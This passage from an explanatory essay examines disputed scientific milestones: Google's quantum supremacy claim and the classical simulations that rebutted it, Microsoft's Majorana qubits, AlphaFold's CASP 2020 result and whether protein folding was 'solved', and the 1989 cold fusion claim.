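The estimate for the classical computer held up much less well. Google had simulated a shorter, 12-cycle version of the task on Summit, then the world's fastest supercomputer. According to Google AI Quantum, producing a million strings took 1.29 hours, and they scored somewhat better than Sycamore's did on the full task. By extrapolation, 14 cycles would have taken 68 days. From 16 cycles on, the program needed more memory than Summit's individual nodes had, so Google's figure of 10,000 years for the full 20 cycles was an estimate for a different program, which splits the circuit in two to save memory but takes far longer.

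Brooks Foxen, a graduate student on Google's team, told Signal Integrity Journal that better hardware and algorithms would probably reduce the number, but that a speedup of 1.5 billion times left the team "comfortable laying claim to this achievement".

IBM, which also builds quantum computers, objected to the baseline. In *Leveraging Secondary Storage to Simulate Deep 54-qubit Sycamore Circuits*, Pednault, Gunnels and colleagues (2019) proposed using the Summit supercomputer's disks as well as its working memory. They would store all 2^53 numbers on disk, about 72 petabytes at eight bytes each, and load them into memory a slice at a time. They estimated that this would take two and a half days and produce the full set of ideal values, rather than Sycamore's faint signal. IBM argued that Google had not reached quantum supremacy in the original meaning of the term.

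Pednault and colleagues did not carry out the calculation. Their method also could not scale much further, because each extra qubit doubles the storage needed, and two more would have exceeded the capacity of Summit's disks. Google could have answered the objection with a slightly larger chip. Other people eventually brought the baseline down by finding better algorithms.

| Who | Machine | Strings | Time | Estimated or run |
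|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martinis and Boixo, 2019 | Supercomputer | 1 million | 10,000 years | Estimated |
| Pednault and colleagues, 2019 | Summit, with its disks | All values | 2.5 days | Estimated |
| Pan, Chen and Zhang, 2022 | 512 graphics processors | 1 million | About 15 hours | Run |
| *Leapfrogging Sycamore*, 2024 | 1,432 graphics processors | 3 million | 86 seconds | Run |

In *Solving the Sampling Problem of the Sycamore Quantum Circuits* (2022), Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang treated the circuit as a network of small tables of numbers, one for each gate. Multiplying the tables together in a good order gives the probability of a string. They then cut a few of the connections, which made the calculation much less demanding but also less accurate. This was accurate enough because Sycamore made errors too, and they only had to match its score. Their score was about 0.0037. As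 Hangleiter explains, the amount of computation this kind of simulation needs falls in proportion to the score it has to reach, so Sycamore's high error rate made it easier to imitate.

In *Leapfrogging Sycamore* (2024), Zhao, Zhong and colleagues report a simulation that produced three million strings in 86 seconds, compared with 600 seconds for Sycamore. Part of the gain came from calculating the probabilities of many candidate strings and keeping the likelier ones, which raises the score without making the whole simulation more exact. They described the result as the first unambiguous experimental refutation of Google's supremacy claim.

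Later chess programs made the arguable claim about Deep Blue look right. Progress in classical computing had the opposite effect on Google's supremacy claim, which was defensible in October 2019 but out of date by 2022. The same improvements that confirmed Google's score also invalidated its comparison with classical computers.

### What noise leaves of the advantage

Theorists wanted an answer that did not depend on who had the best program that year. *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking* (Aaronson and Gunn, 2019) proved that a classical computer cannot efficiently fake a good score, assuming that no efficient program can estimate the probability of a given string even slightly better than by always answering 1/2^n.

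Other researchers have since written fast classical programs that get respectable scores without simulating the circuit properly. They break the circuit into small blocks that are easy to handle, and the result has almost nothing in common with the correct quantum state. Hangleiter compares these programs with the quantum processors by how quickly the score shrinks as circuits get longer. Each cycle multiplies the score by e^(−k), where k is between 0.4 and 0.5 for the best programs and between 0.2 and 0.4 for the Google and Chinese processors. Over 20 cycles, a k of 0.3 leaves a score of about 0.0025, and a k of 0.45 leaves about 0.0001. The quantum processors are ahead for now, but nobody has proved that the classical programs can't improve.

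Aharonov, Gao and colleagues raised a more general objection in *A Polynomial-Time Classical Algorithm for Noisy Random Circuit Sampling* (2023). They proved that if the error rate per gate stays fixed as quantum computers get bigger, the work a classical computer needs to do the same sampling grows only as a power of the number of qubits. Their algorithm is far too slow to simulate any actual experiment, but it shows that noisy machines cannot stay ahead of classical ones just by adding qubits.

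Hangleiter replies that the error rate has not stayed fixed. Engineers have reduced it faster than they have added qubits, and he expects error correction to continue the trend. This seems right for the machines built so far, but the case for a lasting advantage depends partly on a forecast about engineering, which can't be proved mathematically.

### Later claims

Google repeated the experiment with 70 qubits, 32 cycles and lower error rates. In December 2024 it announced that its Willow chip had taken under five minutes to do a random-circuit calculation that would take a supercomputer 10 septillion (10^25) years. Like the earlier estimate of 10,000 years, this one has the weakness of assuming the classical methods of the day, but it could be off by a much larger factor and Willow would still be faster.

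In October 2025 Google announced Quantum Echoes, an algorithm that runs a circuit forwards, disturbs one qubit, runs the circuit backwards and measures how far the disturbance has spread. Google said that Willow did this about 13,000 times faster than the best classical algorithm on the Frontier supercomputer, a much smaller speedup than it had claimed before. It called the advantage verifiable because the result is a single quantity that another quantum computer of similar quality could measure again, which isn't possible with random strings. That would be a real check, though not one made with a classical computer.

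Other groups have also run random circuits. The University of Science and Technology of China used 56 and then 83 qubits. Quantinuum, whose qubits are charged atoms, used 56 and then 98, with scores of around 10% compared with Google's 0.1% or so. According to Hangleiter, the 2019 experiment is still the only one of these that anyone has fully simulated, although the 56-qubit Chinese one is within reach. Claims for boson sampling, a rival method that uses light, have held up less well, and classical computers have matched all but the most recent.

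In March 2025 D-Wave claimed an advantage over classical computers on a useful problem. The company makes quantum annealers, special-purpose machines whose qubits settle gradually towards a low-energy state. In *Beyond-Classical Computation in Quantum Simulation*, published in *Science*, King and colleagues used one to simulate how disordered magnetic materials behave when a magnetic field changes quickly. D-Wave said that its machine solved the hardest cases in minutes, and that the Frontier supercomputer would need nearly a million years and more electricity than the world uses in a year.

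Two rebuttals appeared at almost the same time as D-Wave's *Science* paper, which had been circulating in draft for a year. Joseph Tindall and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute in New York simulated the same kind of materials with modest computing resources and state-of-the-art accuracy, in one case with more than 300 qubits. Linda Mauron and Giuseppe Carleo, at the Swiss university EPFL, used a different method on systems of up to 128 qubits, with accuracy comparable to D-Wave's. Andrew King of D-Wave replied that neither group had covered all of the problems, sizes and measurements in the paper.

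King was right about that, and the rebuttals did not refute the claim for every case. But within days, D-Wave's critics had found better methods, which showed that some of the problems were much easier than D-Wave's comparison suggested. A figure of a million years depends on the assumption that nobody will find such a method.

### Opinion in late 2026

Hangleiter, a theorist who works on these experiments, assumed that almost all of his colleagues accepted that quantum advantage had been achieved. When he asked around, fewer than half did. The poll was informal and has no published numbers, so it is only a rough guide. He found that many people had dismissed Google's claim after the classical simulations of 2021 and 2022 and had not followed the larger experiments since. If so, the rebuttal of Google's first claim has made people less likely to accept later claims that it does not apply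 to.

His own answer, in a version dated 3 December 2026, is that quantum advantage has been achieved, with loopholes. He compares it with the 1980s experiments on entangled particles, which convinced most physicists that quantum mechanics was right about entanglement, although excluding some contrived alternative explanations took decades. He thinks the best counterargument is that the strongest theoretical evidence concerns nearly perfect machines, whereas the quantum advantage experiments were very noisy. He also says the task is close to useless.

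*Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) rates the experiments lower, classing them as "weak unverifiable quantum advantage". It estimates that early practical advantage will require between a million and a billion operations, whereas random-circuit experiments have used thousands.

Most of the new work is therefore about verification. In July 2026, IBM and its partners reported three demonstrations of quantum advantage. In one, with the University of Chicago, the researchers started with a circuit that a classical computer can simulate easily, then added a few gates that make it hard to simulate while keeping the same built-in error checks. This gave them a guaranteed minimum for the quality of the hard calculation, so they did not have to extrapolate from easier ones as Google did. *Game On* (Swayne, 2026) reports that in September Quantinuum researchers demonstrated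 an exponentially growing advantage in a game whose results a classical computer can check efficiently.

IBM also backs a public Quantum Advantage Tracker, which compares each claim with the best classical methods and is designed on the assumption that the lead will shift between quantum and classical computing. This approach is sensible because classical methods keep improving. However, IBM is itself competing to demonstrate quantum advantage, so the tracker is not independent.

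### Microsoft and the missing particle

Microsoft's critics doubt that its "topological" qubits exist, while the existence of Google's qubits is not disputed. Because the Microsoft dispute is over whether the result is right, improvements in classical computing can't settle it.

Ordinary qubits are fragile because a disturbance at one spot can corrupt the information they store. Microsoft wants to spread the information between the two ends of a very thin superconducting wire, in states known as Majorana zero modes. A disturbance at one end could not change the stored value, so a computer might need far fewer qubits for error correction. However, ordinary defects in the wire can produce electrical signals much like those of Majoranas.

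In 2018 a team led by Leo Kouwenhoven, at a Microsoft-funded laboratory in Delft, the Netherlands, reported in *Nature* that the conductance of such a wire had levelled off at exactly the value theory predicts for Majoranas. Two physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, asked for the underlying data and found that the paper had left out measurements that weakened its case. The team retracted the paper in March 2021 and apologised for "insufficient scientific rigour". An expert panel found no fabrication and thought the researchers had been carried away by excitement.

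On 19 February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, which it called the world's first quantum processor powered by topological qubits, and said that useful quantum computers were years away, not decades. On the same day *Nature* published a paper by Microsoft researchers that reported a way to read out whether a device holds an even or odd number of electrons. A topological qubit would need this kind of readout, but it can be done without one. *Nature*'s editors added a note to the published referee reports saying that the results "do not represent evidence for the presence of Majorana zero modes" in the devices. Microsoft replied that it had made progress since submitting the paper a year earlier. In effect, the company declared the milestone in a press release and accompanied it with a peer-reviewed paper that supported a narrower claim.

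Henry Legg, a physicist at the University of St Andrews, criticized the test that Microsoft uses to choose its devices. The Topological Gap Protocol is a software procedure that searches electrical measurements for the signature of a topological state and passes or fails each device. In 2025 Legg argued that the result could change with the range of data used. This comes close to Collins's experimenter's regress, because the best way to calibrate the protocol would be to try it on a wire that everyone agrees has Majoranas, and no such wire exists.

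On 24 June 2026, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed critique by Legg and a reply from Microsoft. Legg argues that the supposed qubit might be only noise, while Microsoft maintains that its measurements justify the claim (Howlett, *Top quantum computer expert claims Microsoft's 'topological qubit' doesn't hold up*, 2026). According to a Russian report, *Ученые высказали новые сомнения в квантовом прорыве Microsoft* (Открытые системы, 2026), the critique targets the Topological Gap Protocol. Accounts differ on which paper Legg was answering. Howlett dates that paper to June 2026, but a Taiwanese report, *《自然》刊載物理學家新論文，質疑微軟的量子運算主張* (TechNews, 2026), links the critique to the chip of February 2025. The earlier date seems more likely because Microsoft had known for some time that the critique was coming.

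Frolov told Howlett that the criticised paper "has no scientific value" and probably needs to be retracted. He had no part in either paper, but he had helped bring about the 2021 retraction.

Microsoft had meanwhile announced a successor, Majorana 2. The company claims, among other things, that the chip keeps quantum information intact for 20 seconds on average, compared with milliseconds for conventional chips (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Microsoft's latest quantum chip is 1,000 times more reliable than its predecessor*). It now promises a practical, scalable machine by 2029. Experts, however, said the original chip had never worked (Howlett, 2026, *Microsoft announces an upgrade to its quantum chip*). Twenty seconds would be impressive whatever the cause, but a long lifetime does not by itself show that a state is topological. It would be more persuasive to move Majoranas around each other, or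 do something equivalent by measurement, and get the results that only Majoranas should give.

### DARPA as a judge

Microsoft's answer to its critics relies heavily on DARPA. Chetan Nayak, who runs Microsoft's quantum hardware work, told Howlett that the agency had moved the company into the final phase of its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative "after independently evaluating our results", including unpublished ones.

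DARPA has much of what an adjudicator needs. It doesn't sell quantum computers, it employs qualified specialists, and companies show it data that journal referees never see. In this programme it asks whether a company could plausibly build, by 2033, a quantum computer whose results are worth more than they cost. Companies advance in stages, and the last stage can be worth around $300 million to each. In February 2025, two weeks before the Majorana 1 announcement, DARPA picked Microsoft and the start-up PsiQuantum for the last phase of an earlier programme, which it later merged into this one.

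But DARPA is asking a different question from Legg. It funds risky ideas, and it may think Microsoft's plan is worth testing further without concluding that the current devices contain Majoranas. It also keeps its detailed reasons confidential, so other physicists can't examine them. Its decision is some evidence in Microsoft's favour, since specialists would presumably have stopped if they had found the evidence worthless. But the decision has not persuaded the critics, and there is no reason a confidential judgment on a different question should have.

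### Money, rules and attention

Much of the federal quantum funding that might seem to be an effect of Google's claim was planned before it. President Trump signed the National Quantum Initiative Act in December 2018, ten months before the announcement. It authorised about $1.2 billion over five years and required the Department of Energy to set up quantum research centres. The department announced $625 million for five of them in August 2020. Federal spending on quantum research rose from about $450 million in the 2019 financial year to about $670 million in 2020. Google's news may have helped in the final negotiations over the 2020 budget, but agencies had drawn up their requests months earlier.

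Share prices reacted, but not in proportion to the evidence. Alphabet, Google's parent company, gained about 5% the day after the Willow announcement in December 2024. D-Wave's shares rose steeply in the week of its *Science* paper, even though the rebuttals were already public. D-Wave also published its annual results that week and forecast record quarterly revenue, so the paper's effect cannot be isolated. The sharpest movement followed a remark that was not based on an experiment. In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that very useful quantum computers were probably 20 years away, and D-Wave, IonQ and Rigetti each lost more than a third of their value in a day.

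When the US Commerce Department restricted exports of quantum computers in September 2024, it set thresholds for the number of qubits and their error rate. Regulators have not used supremacy as a criterion. Under the Commerce Department's rule, a machine with 34 to 99 qubits is covered only if its two-qubit gates fail at most once in 10,000 operations. Sycamore, the machine that started the argument about supremacy, had an error rate about sixty times that limit and would not have been covered. Officials could write and enforce such a rule without taking a side in that argument.

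The clearest effect was on what researchers chose to work on. Classical simulation of quantum circuits was an active field before 2019, and Google itself needed it for its comparison. After the announcement, research groups targeted Sycamore's circuits and said so in the titles of their papers. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the leading award in supercomputing, for simulating the circuits in 304 seconds, although the strings it produced, unlike Sycamore's, were not independent of one another. Physicists can also use these methods to simulate quantum materials, and Tindall's group used related ones to challenge D-Wave's claim. In the Microsoft dispute, by contrast, critics have spent much of their effort reanalysing the company's data and arguing about its protocol, and other laboratories can't easily repeat the experiments without devices of the same kind.

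## Protein structure prediction: was the problem solved in 2020?

On 30 November 2020, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaFold was a solution to the 50-year-old problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind had entered AlphaFold in a public contest that had scored such predictions since 1994, whereas DARPA assesses Microsoft's qubits in private. Almost nobody disputed the scores, but biologists argued about whether the problem had been "solved", and they still disagree on parts of that question.

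### Predicting a shape and explaining it

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain is typically several hundred amino acids long and folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is cheap to find because DNA encodes it, but the shape is expensive to find. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026), an economic study of AlphaFold's effects, estimates that determining one structure experimentally costs around $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Researchers usually have to grow the protein into crystals and fire X-rays at them, or freeze it and image it with an electron microscope. They have done this for fewer than one in a thousand of the proteins whose amino acid order they know.

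Christian Anfinsen won a Nobel Prize in 1972 after arguing that a protein's amino acid sequence alone should determine its shape. Researchers still had to find out how to predict the final shape from the sequence, and how the chain folds into it. The second question is puzzling because, as the biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969, the chain cannot go through every possible shape. Some proteins fold within milliseconds, but even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, going through them all would take 10^34 seconds, and the universe is only about 4 × 10^17 seconds old.

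A program could predict a protein's final shape without explaining how the protein folds into it. Scientists and journalists have used "the protein folding problem" to mean both predicting the shape and explaining the folding, which caused much of the dispute in 2020 over whether the problem had been solved.

### A judge that was already there

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, or CASP, in 1994. Every two years, laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose structures they have just determined or will soon determine. The organisers release only the sequences, around 100 teams submit predicted structures, and independent assessors compare these with the experimental results. The teams cannot look up the answers because the experimental structures are unpublished. Moult said in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology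 Breakthroughs* that without such clear results, researchers would have spent years on methods that did not work.

CASP's main score is the GDT_TS, short for "global distance test, total score". The assessors lay the predicted structure over the experimental one as closely as they can. They then measure how far one particular carbon atom in each amino acid is from its correct position. The unit is the ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre, which is a little less than the width of an atom. They work out what percentage of the amino acids lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, and take the average:

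GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

Suppose a protein has 200 amino acids, and a team places 120 of them within 1 ångström, 170 within 2, 190 within 4 and all 200 within 8. The percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, so the score is their average, 85. A better prediction with percentages of 75, 92, 98 and 100 would score 91.25, even though a quarter of its amino acids would be more than 1 ångström out of place.

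The assessors had long treated a score of about 90 as equivalent to an experimental result. Above that score, the differences between a prediction and the experimental structure are roughly as large as the errors in the experiment. The threshold was informal, but it existed before DeepMind reached it, whereas most definitions of AGI have no threshold set in advance.

### AlphaFold 2 at the 2020 contest

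AlphaFold 2, the version DeepMind entered in 2020, is a neural network trained on about 170,000 known structures. Given a new sequence, it first collects similar sequences from other organisms. If the 85th amino acid in a protein differs between species whenever the 20th does, the two probably touch in the folded protein, so a change in one does harm unless the other changes to match. Many such clues together rule out most shapes. The network makes a rough guess at the structure, uses it to reconsider the clues, and repeats the process. It ends with a predicted structure and an estimate of how accurate each part is.

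Winning average scores at CASP had rarely passed 40 before 2018, when the first AlphaFold reached nearly 60. In 2020, DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) reported a median of 92.4 across all targets and 87.0 in the hardest category, where the nearest rival was about 25 points behind. The result was so good that the organisers wondered whether DeepMind had cheated. One assessor, Andrei Lupas, set an extra test with a protein whose structure his laboratory had failed to solve for almost ten years. His team was able to solve the structure using AlphaFold's model.

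Mohammed AlQuaraishi, a computational biologist who had been working on the same problem, reviewed the full results in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). AlphaFold did best on 88 of 97 targets, and only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. Two were probably proteins without a single fixed shape, and the other three normally exist as part of a larger complex. He had not expected most predictions to pass 90 until the late 2020s.

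### What they said was solved

CASP's organisers announced the result in *Artificial intelligence solution to a 50-year-old science challenge could ‘revolutionise’ medical research* (2020). Their claim was fairly careful despite the headline. They said that AlphaFold had matched laboratory accuracy for about two-thirds of the targets and that the problem was "largely solved for single proteins". They described complexes, in which several proteins fit together, as the next challenge.

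DeepMind called AlphaFold "a solution to a 50-year-old grand challenge in biology" and said that CASP's organisers had recognised it as one. It defined the protein folding problem as finding out what shapes proteins fold into, which leaves out how they fold. Further down, it acknowledged that not every prediction would be perfect and that it had much to learn about complexes and about how proteins interact with DNA or small molecules, but the headline claim no longer included the qualifiers "largely" and "for single proteins". Moult blurred the distinction between the shape and the folding process in a comment for DeepMind's announcement. He described the problem as "how do proteins fold up", which sounds like the question AlphaFold had not answered.

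AlQuraishi thought most people at the conference agreed the single-protein problem was solved, even though AlphaFold had just made part of their research obsolete. Judging by Twitter, people in more distant fields were more divided. The specialists were satisfied first, probably because they knew how hard it was to do well at CASP. In Pinch and Bijker's story about the shape of the Sun, by contrast, the wider community accepted an answer before all the specialists did.

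### Which objections have lasted

Most objections were that a high GDT_TS is not the same as solving protein folding. Hardly anyone argued that the scores were wrong or that DeepMind's rivals were weak.

The clearest objection is that AlphaFold did not explain the folding process itself. AlQuraishi listed five problems that people call "protein folding", from predicting part of a protein's structure to following the whole process by which it folds. He thought AlphaFold had solved the prediction of single protein structures and that most of the other problems were now engineering. He considered the folding process still a scientific problem, which might take five years or a hundred to solve. The objection still holds because later versions of AlphaFold also predict finished structures and do not show how a chain folds, which IBM had planned to study with Blue Gene.

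In 2020 AlphaFold handled only one chain at a time, and critics rightly objected that it could not predict complexes. DeepMind released a version for complexes in 2021, and CASP's *17th Community Wide Experiment* (2026) records large gains on them in the 2022 contest. The organisers then found a "performance plateau" in 2024. The objection is now much weaker, but predicting complexes is still not a solved problem.

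Another problem with CASP's scoring is that the median of 92.4 does not show whether AlphaFold arranged the parts of large proteins correctly. *AlphaFold and the future of structural biology* (2023), an editorial in several crystallography journals, explained that when teams fail to predict this arrangement, the assessors score the parts separately. Many of AlphaFold's models, including some from the 2020 contest, had the parts roughly right but at the wrong angles to each other.

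Proteins also move, and many have more than one working shape. Chakravarty, Lee and Porter (2024) reviewed AlphaFold's performance on alternative shapes and found that it often predicted them inaccurately, with low confidence or not at all. That was still a problem in June 2026. *Toward Experiment-Guided AlphaFold* (2026), from the Institute of Science and Technology Austria, reports that the program tends to reduce varied structures to one dominant shape. It proposes guiding AlphaFold with experimental data, which rather supports the people who said in 2020 that experiments would still be necessary.

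Critics objected that AlphaFold was too inaccurate for drug design, because its typical error of 1.6 ångströms was about the length of a chemical bond, while chemists want to know where atoms are to within about 0.3. They also complained that users would not know which predictions to distrust. AlphaFold's confidence estimates address much of the second complaint, because they match its real accuracy fairly well. But after a team led by Thomas Terwilliger compared predictions with experimental data, Berkeley Lab reported that even the most confident predictions had about twice the errors of high-quality experimental structures. About 10% of the most confident predictions were too inaccurate for the detailed work of drug discovery. AlphaFold 3 can model a protein together with a drug molecule, which AlphaFold 2 could not, but it does not place every atom to within a fraction of an ångström.

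One objection was that AlphaFold 2 needed a list of related sequences as well as the protein's own, whereas Anfinsen's idea was that the protein's own sequence should be enough. This makes little difference to a biologist who only wants the structure, but it matters more to anyone who hoped that solving the problem would mean understanding the physics. According to the 2023 editorial, such programs learn patterns but "almost nothing about physics and chemistry".

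### The code

AlQuraishi also complained that DeepMind had disclosed too little about its method. After the 2018 contest, DeepMind had explained its method well enough for other groups to reproduce it, but he called its 2020 talk "almost entirely devoid of detail". DeepMind addressed this in July 2021 by publishing the method and the code. At the same time, DeepMind and the European Molecular Biology Laboratory opened a free database of 365,000 predicted structures, including nearly all human proteins. By July 2022 the database held more than 200 million structures, covering almost every known protein. The two organisations left out viral proteins for safety reasons.

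The same dispute recurred with AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which develops drugs, published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. Other researchers could use it only through a website that limited daily use and the choice of molecules. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting that they could neither check the paper properly nor build on it. In November 2024 Google DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and let academics apply for the trained model.

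The most likely reason for the change in policy is that by 2024 accurate predictions of how drugs bind were commercially valuable, and Isomorphic Labs was in business to use them. Other groups have since built open alternatives. *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* (Callaway and Naddaf, 2026) describes an open-source atlas, made with the program ESMFold2, that goes far beyond AlphaFold's database.

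In October 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry "for protein structure prediction". The other half went to David Baker for designing new proteins. The phrase "protein structure prediction" describes what AlphaFold had done in 2020 better than DeepMind's headline did. For single proteins, the prize probably ended what was left of the argument.

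### What structural biologists did next

Hill and Stein looked at 61,638 experimental structures that researchers deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, between 2017 and early 2024. The rate of deposits hardly changed after AlphaFold 2's release, and neither did the rate of publication in leading journals. If AlphaFold had made experiments unnecessary, laboratories should have started doing fewer of them. Near the end of the period, more than 60% of the new structures came from data collected after the release, so laboratories were not simply finishing old projects.

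Researchers were working differently, however. To interpret X-ray data, they usually start from a similar structure that somebody has already solved. When there isn't a similar structure, AlphaFold can supply the starting model. By the end of the period, when researchers reported a starting model for a structure with no close solved relative, it was an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

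*AI in Science* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025), a better-known study from the Innovation Growth Lab, found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45–49% more experimental structures. Google DeepMind (2025) has cited this as independent evidence of AlphaFold's impact, although the Innovation Growth Lab acknowledges the company's support for the study. The more serious problem is that the study cannot establish cause and effect. It treats citing AlphaFold as a sign of using it, and the authors say they can't rule out that the scientists who adopted it were already more productive. That would fit Hill and Stein's finding that the total hardly changed. Hill and Stein also cite work by Yu showing that highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold.

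Economists disagree about whether AlphaFold has sent researchers towards unfamiliar proteins. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared proteins that AlphaFold predicts well with those it predicts badly, before and after its release. For a protein with complete, confident coverage, new deposits rose by 41%, and follow-up work on proteins that already had a structure rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase, and structures with novel folds became less common. The paper's explanation is that a good prediction makes it less worthwhile to find a protein's basic shape by experiment, but easier to study what the protein does.

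Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*. The share of experimental work on novel proteins had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold's release, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend.

The results differ partly because of definitions. Sun and colleagues count a protein as novel if nobody had earlier deposited one with a closely similar sequence. Such a protein may still have a familiar fold, so the share of novel proteins might not fall even as new folds become rarer. But the two papers also conflict directly, because Sun and colleagues found the shift mainly among proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, where Mohnen and Gans found no increase in first structures. It is too early to choose between them. Sun and colleagues compare their results with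 a projection of an earlier trend, so other changes around 2021 could have contributed, although papers that did not cite AlphaFold showed no similar shift. Mohnen and Gans have a tighter comparison, but the proteins AlphaFold predicts well already differed from the others in how much scientists knew about them.

### Did "solved" draw money and people away?

There is some evidence that it did. The 2023 editorial mentioned anecdotal reports that reviewers of grants and papers thought AlphaFold had made experimental structural biology redundant. A reviewer who believes that may reject a good proposal. The editorial gave no numbers, and the studies of deposits can't supply them because they count only the experiments laboratories did, not the ones they couldn't get funded. Funding cuts could also take years to show up in the archive.

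Most of the measured evidence points the other way. Experimental work did not fall. According to Mohnen and Gans, laboratories deposited a larger share of structures showing alternative shapes and proteins bound to other molecules, two of the things AlphaFold 2 was bad at predicting. Hill and Stein found that research on topics such as function and disease, excluding structure determination, rose by 16–25% for proteins with no previous experimental structure, relative to other proteins. They found no similar increase in early drug research, though their estimate was noisy. They suspect that scientists need to learn more about what these proteins do before anyone will design drugs for them.

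None of these studies can separate the effects of the announcement from those of the tool. The claim came in November 2020, and the free code and database followed eight months later. A biologist who changed projects in 2022 may have done so because of the headlines, but more likely because the predicted structures were useful. If DeepMind had made the same announcement but kept the program to itself, the effects might have been quite different.

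Slow progress since 2020 doesn't prove that funders lost interest, either. In the August 2026 essay *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, couteiral describes the recent gains as marginal and estimates that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at current prices. At that price, a lack of money for computing can hardly be the main obstacle.

Calling the problem "solved" may have reduced trust in AlphaFold, as the failure of Google's first supremacy claim seems to have reduced trust in later quantum experiments. A writer for the Biophysical Society had some sympathy for colleagues who refuse to trust the program, because the media had told them the problem was solved and this "was never going to be true". The writer thought the lesson was especially relevant to the hype about AGI.

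CASP itself came close to ending in 2025. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had supported it since 2012 with a grant worth $638,990 in the 2024 financial year, according to NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)*. The grant period ended on 31 May 2025, and that summer it was unclear whether the contest could continue. This is weak evidence that funders lose interest in a contest once its problem is declared solved. The NIH was delaying and cancelling grants in many fields that year, and it had gone on funding CASP for more than four years after the organisers declared the problem largely solved.

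The contest continued after 2020. More than 100 research centres submitted predictions in 2026, according to CASP, and the results conference opened on 30 November, six years to the day after DeepMind's announcement. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin had come first in several categories, including predicting single proteins, complexes and the number of copies of each protein in a complex, and judging the accuracy of predictions.

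## Fusion: the false claim of 1989 and the ignition shot of 2022

On 23 March 1989, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann told a press conference at the University of Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar of water at room temperature. They had no agreed test for the claim, whereas the contest that DeepMind entered had a scoring system older than the company. Within a few months most scientists had concluded that Pons and Fleischmann were wrong. A later fusion claim held up. In December 2022 the US government announced that a laser experiment in California had released more energy than the laser delivered, which met a definition of success that an outside committee had adopted 25 years earlier. Critics accepted the measurement but pointed out that the laser had drawn roughly a hundred times as much energy from the grid as the experiment released.

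### Heat without neutrons

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. Nuclei repel each other, so they normally fuse only at temperatures of millions of degrees. The electrochemists Pons and Fleischmann used simple equipment. They placed a palladium electrode and a platinum one in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. An electric current split the heavy water into deuterium and oxygen, and the palladium absorbed much of the deuterium. They said their cells gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain, and concluded that deuterium nuclei must be fusing inside the palladium. They also claimed to have detected neutrons, which deuterium fusion produces.

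The US Energy Department asked a panel of scientists to assess the claim. The panel's report, the Energy Research Advisory Board's *Cold Fusion Research* (1989), explains why the neutron measurements were evidence against Pons and Fleischmann. The two usual reactions between deuterium nuclei are about equally common and release 3.27 and 4.03 million electronvolts (MeV), an average of 3.65 MeV. One watt is 6.24 × 10^12 MeV a second, so a watt of fusion heat requires about 1.7 × 10^12 reactions a second. Half of them produce a neutron, so a cell producing one watt should emit about 850 billion neutrons a second, enough to give a fatal dose of radiation to anyone who sat beside it for an hour. Pons and Fleischmann reported about a billion times fewer neutrons than their heat required.

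The panel also found no reason to expect fusion in palladium. Deuterium nuclei are about 0.17 nanometres apart in the metal, more than twice as far apart as in ordinary deuterium gas, where they almost never fuse. The panel calculated that a mass of the gas equal to the Sun's would produce one fusion a year.

Supporters suggested that an unknown process might pass the energy straight into the metal as vibration, without radiation. The panel replied that fusion would still leave helium or tritium behind. Nobody had found helium in the electrodes, and the few reports of tritium described amounts far too small to account for the heat.

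The remaining evidence was the heat itself, which was harder to measure than it looked. Suppose a cell takes half an amp at 4 volts, which is 2 watts. Splitting the water uses 1.53 volts times the current, or about 0.76 watts, and that energy leaves with the gas. The experimenter therefore expects the other 1.24 watts to appear as heat. If the cell gives off 1.44 watts, it seems to have 0.2 watts of excess heat, or 10% of the input. But if about a quarter of the gas had turned back into water inside the cell, that would account for the extra 0.2 watts. The panel noted that most of the claimed excesses were well below the amount subtracted for the gas. Most groups that used sealed cells, which recombine all the gas on purpose, found no excess.

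Pons and Fleischmann reported excess heat of 5% to 111% in nine cells. The panel's table of results lists "none" under controls for their work. The obvious control was the same cell with ordinary water, which should not have produced excess heat.

### Caltech, MIT and Harwell

Other scientists tried to repeat the experiment within hours of the announcement. The panel listed published work from five groups that found excess heat, including two at Texas A&M and one at Stanford, and from 13 that did not. Nathan Lewis's group at Caltech ran five cells and found no excess heat, neutrons, tritium or helium. An MIT group found no excess heat in more than 200 hours. At Harwell, the British nuclear laboratory, researchers advised by Fleischmann ran 11 cells for up to 33 days, alongside 14 control cells, and also failed to reproduce the result.

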